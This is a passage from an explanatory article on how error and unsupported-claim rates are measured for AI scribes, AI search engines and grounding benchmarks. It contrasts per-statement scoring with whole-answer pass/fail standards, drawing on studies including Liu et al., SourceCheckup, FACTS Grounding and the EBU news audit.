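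The 69.7-point difference is specific to this list of candidate errors. Claude Opus 5 had searched each note 12 times and was meant to propose too many errors rather than too few, so the list contained many debatable cases whose classification depended on the instruction. The standard would have mattered much less if the candidates had been plainly wrong doses. The panel also ran only once, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. The result shows that wording alone can move a reported rate from about a quarter of notes to nearly all of them, but it can't be used to convert the rates reported in other studies.

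According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires organisations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but its guidance sets no standard for measuring that rate. Two suppliers could therefore honestly report rates that differ severalfold for notes of the same quality.

None of these studies can identify the correct rate, because choosing between each study's standards requires a further judgment, which depends on a standard of its own. Vachhani and colleagues used human annotators with unpublished instructions. The clinicians in the scribe audit were given flagged errors and asked whether they were genuine, and that question was itself an instruction. Counting errors can't settle whether a note may contain an unstated diagnosis, because that depends partly on what the note is for.

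AI reviewers are also poor at detecting omissions, and changing the standard does not fix this. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested eight ways of using a model as a judge on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instruction changed how often a judge flagged a note, but did not make it usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Having a model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note worked better, although the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission. A lenient review of the scribes' notes can therefore recover omissions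 that the strict panel dismissed, but not those that the first search never found.

Clinician-written notes don't provide an answer key either. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of them, from two public collections, against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second, and the most common problem was missing information. An earlier evaluation cited by Asgari and colleagues reported about one error and four omissions per human-written note in the first collection. That is about half the number Fox and colleagues found there, though the two evaluations may not have covered exactly the same notes.

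## Whole-answer standards in product audits and benchmarks

The scribe audit counted a clinical note as flawed if it had at least one confirmed error. Some evaluators of chatbots and search products similarly pass an answer only if every sentence in it is fully supported, so one unsupported detail fails the whole answer. If sentences average 4.4 claims and each claim has an independent 5% chance of error, about 84% of eight-sentence answers would fail.

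### Four AI search engines in 2023

The best-known audit of AI search evaluated answers sentence by sentence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, which answered questions in prose with links to web pages. They gave each product 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The answers date from February and March 2023, so the results are now out of date.

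The 34 annotators worked on Mechanical Turk and had to pass a qualification test. They first rated how fluent and how useful the whole answer was. Next they set aside sentences with nothing to check, such as questions to the user. Few sentences qualified, because Liu and colleagues wanted a source even for "The Pope is Catholic". Finally, the annotators applied the "according to" test from AIS to the remaining sentences and their citations. This produced two scores:

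Citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ sentences that need support

Citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

A sentence counts toward citation recall only if its citations together support all of it. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts toward citation precision only under the same condition. One example sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Together the pages support the whole sentence, so it passes and both citations count. If the second page had supported neither benefit, the sentence would have failed and the first citation would not have counted.

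| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The headline result from Liu and colleagues was that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. This is an average of four very different products, and without YouChat it would be 65%. YouChat often gave no citations, and a sentence without a citation fails whether or not it is true. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that they measured verifiability, not factuality.

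The usefulness ratings show the risk of judging a whole answer by impression. Annotators rated YouChat the most useful, although only about one in nine of its sentences had full support. Across the products, usefulness fell as citation precision rose (correlation −0.96), but that correlation is based on only four data points.

### SourceCheckup: statements and answers from the same data

SourceCheckup, a program by researchers at Stanford, scores both individual statements and whole answers. It generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and has GPT-4 check every statement against the sources. A statement passes if at least one source in the answer supports it, and an answer passes if all its statements do. The researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions. The figures here come from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*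 (2024), the researchers' account of their preprint. A journal version of the preprint followed in 2025.

For the best model, GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Both figures come from the same answers and the same judge, so the second is higher only because it counts answers instead of statements.

That is a smaller jump than independent errors would produce. With 30% of statements unsupported, half the answers would fail if each had only two statements, and 83% would fail if each had five. The errors therefore probably clustered in certain answers. The two figures also show roughly how bad the failed answers were, because those answers contain all the unsupported statements. If answers were of equal length:

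Unsupported share within failed answers = 30% ÷ 50% = 60%

A typical failed answer was thus mostly unsupported. A reader could not infer this from either published figure alone, since nearly half of answers could have failed over a single unsupported detail each, and the 30% of statements that were unsupported could have been spread evenly across all answers.

Support also depended on the type of question. On questions from a Reddit forum where patients ask doctors for advice, only 30% of the same model's answers were fully supported.

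Doctors checked the automated judge, GPT-4, by reviewing hundreds of statements with their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours GPT-4 because a consensus smooths out individual slips, which makes it easier to match than a single doctor's judgment. A fairer test would measure how often one doctor matches the consensus of the others. The check also covered only single statements, and a judge's errors compound over a whole answer.

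A fully supported answer can also be poor medical advice. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, separates whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. An answer can cite a real study that supports its claim and still be inadequate because the study is outdated and its patients differ from the user.

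### How FACTS Grounding reaches one verdict per answer

Google DeepMind publishes only whole-answer results for its FACTS Grounding benchmark. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. Language models judge an answer accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so a single unsupported claim of this kind makes the whole answer inaccurate.

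One of the judging instructions gives each sentence a label. The example document says that apples are red and bananas are yellow.

| Sentence in the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported |
| Enjoy your fruit! | Needs no support |

Either of the two middle sentences alone would fail the answer. False and unsupported statements get different labels but lead to the same verdict. The instruction also requires the judge to choose "unsupported" unless the evidence is indisputable, so a partly supported statement fails.

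A judge could decide whether a whole answer is accurate without checking each sentence separately. Jacovi and colleagues tried this on about 400 answers that people had already judged, and it worked badly.

| Judge | Method | Inaccurate answers passed | Accurate answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One overall verdict | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Sentence by sentence | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | One overall verdict | 95% | 4% |
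| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sentence by sentence | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One overall verdict | 73% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sentence by sentence | 34% | 35% |

GPT-4o missed nearly every bad answer when asked for one verdict on the whole answer. It caught far more when it checked each sentence, but it also rejected more good answers. The benchmark used the sentence-by-sentence method for its GPT-4o and Gemini judges, and a different method that made fewer false rejections for its Claude judge. Each tested model's score was the share of its answers that passed, averaged over the three judges.

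An all-or-nothing rule rewards saying very little. A model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report would support this, but the reply gives no reasons. The judges therefore also decide whether an answer addresses the request, and an answer that doesn't is counted as inaccurate. In the first version, all three judges had to agree before an answer was disqualified, which removed only the worst cases. Disqualifying answers lowered most scores by one to three points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%.

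The current version keeps the prompts but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, gave these scores in December 2025, for models that are now at least a year old:

| Model | Answers judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
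| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

The best score fell from 83.6% to 74.2% between versions, even though the models were newer. The change of judges could explain the whole drop. Cheng and colleagues compared the old and new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. The number of those answers each judge passed can be calculated from their published precision and recall figures.

| Who judged the same 320 answers | Share passed |
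|---|---|
| Human raters | 79% |
| The three original judges, on average | 86% |
| The two new judges, on average | 70% |

The new judges are thus harsher than people, while the old ones were more lenient. The new judges also make many errors on individual answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of the answers that people had rejected, and GPT-5 failed 27% of those that people had accepted. If both judges made errors at the same rates for every model, a model whose answers were all fully grounded would score only about 78%. The rates probably vary between models, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that judge errors account for some of the 26 points that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost.

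### News answers in 2025

In some audits, people still judge whole answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one with the BBC in May and June 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

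The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor errors that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant errors that could. An answer failed if it had a significant issue on any criterion, and 45% of answers did. If minor issues also counted, 81% failed. EBU (2025) listed the 45% figure, but not the 81% figure, among the key findings in its press release.

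The verdict combines very different faults. The table's inaccuracy columns are calculated from the published counts and exclude misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant inaccuracy | Any inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 50% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
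| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 46% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall because of its sourcing problems, which included giving no direct sources. It had the fewest significant inaccuracies, so reading the 76% as a hallucination rate would wrongly make it look the least accurate.

The broadcasters had an interest in finding problems, because they were judging how other companies' products use the broadcasters' journalism and they want regulators to act on the results. Project teams checked every significant issue for evidence, which guards against exaggerated findings but would not reveal issues that a journalist had missed.

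### Corrections in research reports

AI-written research reports are much longer than news answers, so judging each one as a whole is an even stricter standard. *DealsFlow* (2026) presents a system that writes reports on start-ups for venture capital investors. Two reviewers checked all 240 cited claims in 20 reports and agreed on 92.9% of them before resolving their disagreements.

| Unit and standard | Failure rate |
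|---|---|
| Cited claims, lenient | 6.7% |
| Cited claims, half credit | 11.3% |
| Cited claims, strict | 15.8% |
| Reports that needed a correction | 70% |

The same 20 reports could therefore be described as 93% supported in an advertisement or 70% defective in a critical review. The 70% figure is imprecise because there are so few reports, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 48% to 85%.

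The 70% also differs slightly from a strict whole-report rate. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down overstated or partly supported claims, eight removed or replaced unsupported ones, three repaired citations, and six added important matters that the report had left out. So a report could need correcting even if all its claims were supported. But 38 claims lacked full support and only 23 corrections dealt with existing claims, so the reviewers apparently let some partly supported claims stand.

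### When should one sentence fail an answer?

A whole-answer rule makes sense for a reader who will act on everything in the answer. In one SourceCheckup case, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator, but the source it cited discussed only another type. The well-supported sentences around that advice don't help a doctor who follows it. The rule also suits a company that sends generated answers straight to customers and wants to know how many it can send without reading them first.

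A company can't work out how many of its answers contain an error from the share of sentences that lack support. Suppose two systems write ten-sentence answers, and 10% of each system's sentences lack support. The first system has one unsupported sentence in every answer, while the second has one answer in ten that is entirely unsupported. The whole-answer failure rate is 100% for the first and 10% for the second. The company might well prefer the second, but an editor who checks every sentence might find the first easier to repair. A reader who takes only one fact from each answer faces the same risk with either system.

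The main objection to the all-or-nothing standard is that it penalizes long answers. Huang and colleagues found that a single research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements. If each statement in a 200-statement report independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, 87% of reports would fail. At 3%, almost all would fail, so the standard would barely distinguish a careful system from one that makes three times as many errors. It also gives developers a reason to shorten answers. Disqualifying evasive answers limits this, but a brief answer that barely meets the request still has fewer chances to fail than a thorough one.

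A whole-answer standard also doesn't distinguish between a failed answer that needs a small edit and one that needs a complete rewrite. The 14 faulty *DealsFlow* reports needed about two corrections each, whereas most of the statements in a typical failed SourceCheckup answer probably had no support.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each report on the average support for its claims and on the share of claims with full support, rather than giving it a single verdict. It checks each claim against each cited source separately. Neither score shows how many reports a reader could use unchanged. For that, an evaluator has to publish the labels grouped by answer, so that readers can count either failed claims or failed answers. Liu and colleagues released their annotations in 2023, so anyone can still calculate a whole-answer rate for those four search engines.
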